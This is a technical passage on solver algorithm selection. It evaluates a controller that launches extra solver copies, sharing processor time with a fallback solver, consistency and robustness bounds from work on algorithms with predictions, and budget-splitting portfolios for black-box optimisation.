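The controller used 43% less processor time than always running four copies. This saving matters only if other work can use the idle processors. In the experiment, each job reserved four processors throughout, and the reserved time fell by only 6%.

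The controller solved four more instances than running one copy did, but the difference is probably due to chance (p = 0.125). On two of the four, the controller never started any extra copies. Running four copies from the start should also solve everything the controller solves, unless the copies slow each other down.

Records of about 100,000 earlier runs provide better evidence about the signal, and show that it is informative but weak. In simulations, the controller would have started extra copies in half the cases, including 70% of those where they would have solved an instance that the first copy missed. It would have solved 46.2% of the cases, compared with 45.7% if it had started extra copies at random equally often.

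*BenLOC* (2025), a benchmark for choosing solver settings, notes that measurements from later in a run may predict better but take extra time. This leaves less time to act on the prediction. In black-box optimisation, switching solvers during a run could in principle beat choosing one at the start, since one solver can continue from where another stopped. *Greedy Restart Schedules* (2025) reports that studies have often found this gain hard to achieve.

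### Sharing time with a fallback

The last safeguard needs neither a confidence score nor a signal from the run. The system gives half the processor to the selected solver and half to a fallback, and stops at the first correct answer. If the two need $t_s$ and $t_f$ seconds alone, the pair finishes after

$$\min(2t_s,\, 2t_f) = 2\min(t_s, t_f).$$

The pair takes at most twice as long as the fallback alone, however bad the selection, and at most twice as long as the oracle when the selection is perfect. These bounds ignore the time spent computing features and switching between programs. They also require a way to recognise a correct answer, so they don't apply to most uses of language models.

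If the selected solver gets 90% of the processor and the fallback gets 10%, a well-chosen solver takes only 11% longer than it would alone, but the fallback can take ten times as long.

Research on algorithms with predictions studies this trade-off in general. It measures an algorithm by the ratio of its cost to the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the instance. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) defines an algorithm as $\alpha$-consistent if this ratio approaches $\alpha$ as the prediction error goes to zero, and $\beta$-robust if the ratio never exceeds $\beta$, however bad the predictions are. *On Dynamic Graph Algorithms with Predictions* (2023) describes half-and-half sharing as a general way to obtain robustness by running an algorithm that uses predictions alongside one with a worst-case guarantee.

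Half-and-half sharing is 2-consistent relative to the oracle. If the fallback shares its half equally among all $k$ solvers, the oracle's choice always gets at least $1/(2k)$ of the processor, so the system is $2k$-robust. If the fallback is the single best solver, the slowdown relative to the oracle may be unbounded, because that solver may never finish.

On the fourth instance in the table, ACAA selects A, and the natural fallback is B, the single best solver. Both time out, so sharing the processor between them fails too. Over all four instances, sharing with B closes only 10% of the gap, slightly less than ACAA alone. Sharing equally among A, B and C solves the fourth instance in 90 seconds. If A got half the processor and all three solvers split the rest equally, C would get only a sixth and need 180 seconds.

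That would still be within the sixfold bound but over the 100-second limit. When there is a deadline, a bound on running time does not bound the loss from a wrong choice.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) illustrates the trade-off with the decision of how long to rent skis before buying them. Suppose renting costs 1 a day and buying costs 100. A skier who trusts a prediction of a short season and keeps renting would pay 1,000 if the season lasted 1,000 days. A skier who uses no predictions, rents for 99 days and buys on the 100th never pays more than twice the minimum.

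Kumar and colleagues use the prediction to decide when the skier buys. In one version, the skier buys on day 50 if the prediction is for a long season and on day 200 if it is for a short one. The cost is then at most 1.5 times the minimum when the prediction is right, and at most 3 times the minimum when it is wrong. Relying more on the prediction lowers the first limit and raises the second.

An algorithm that uses predictions to schedule jobs of unknown length has a proven consistency of $1/\lambda$ and a robustness of $2/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1/2$, its schedule is within a factor of 2 of the best when the predictions are correct, and within a factor of 4 however wrong they are. The same bounds follow from giving half the processor to the predicted order and half to equal time-sharing, which is itself within a factor of 2 of the best schedule.

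Sharing a budget among several runs can work better than even a perfect choice of one solver. Dinu, Vermetten and Doerr (2026), in *Similarity-based Portfolio Construction for Black-box Optimization*, divided a fixed number of function evaluations among several runs of four solvers. For each of three problem dimensions, they built the split using 900 artificial functions and tested it on 100 others. The table shows how much, on average, the split improved the chance of reaching a range of target values compared with the single best solver.

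| Method | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour selector, one solver | −0.3% |
| Oracle, one solver | 4.6% |
| Same split for every function | 15.7% |
| Split adjusted to similar functions | 15.8% |
| Oracle, best split for each function | 20.4% |

The fixed split beat the oracle because the oracle had to use its whole budget on a single run, which can be unlucky. Several shorter runs, sometimes of the same solver, gave more chances of success, and the best result is easy to pick by comparing the values found. Adjusting the split to each function barely improved the results. The training and test functions came from the same generator, so the experiment doesn't show how well a fixed split would perform on unfamiliar problems.
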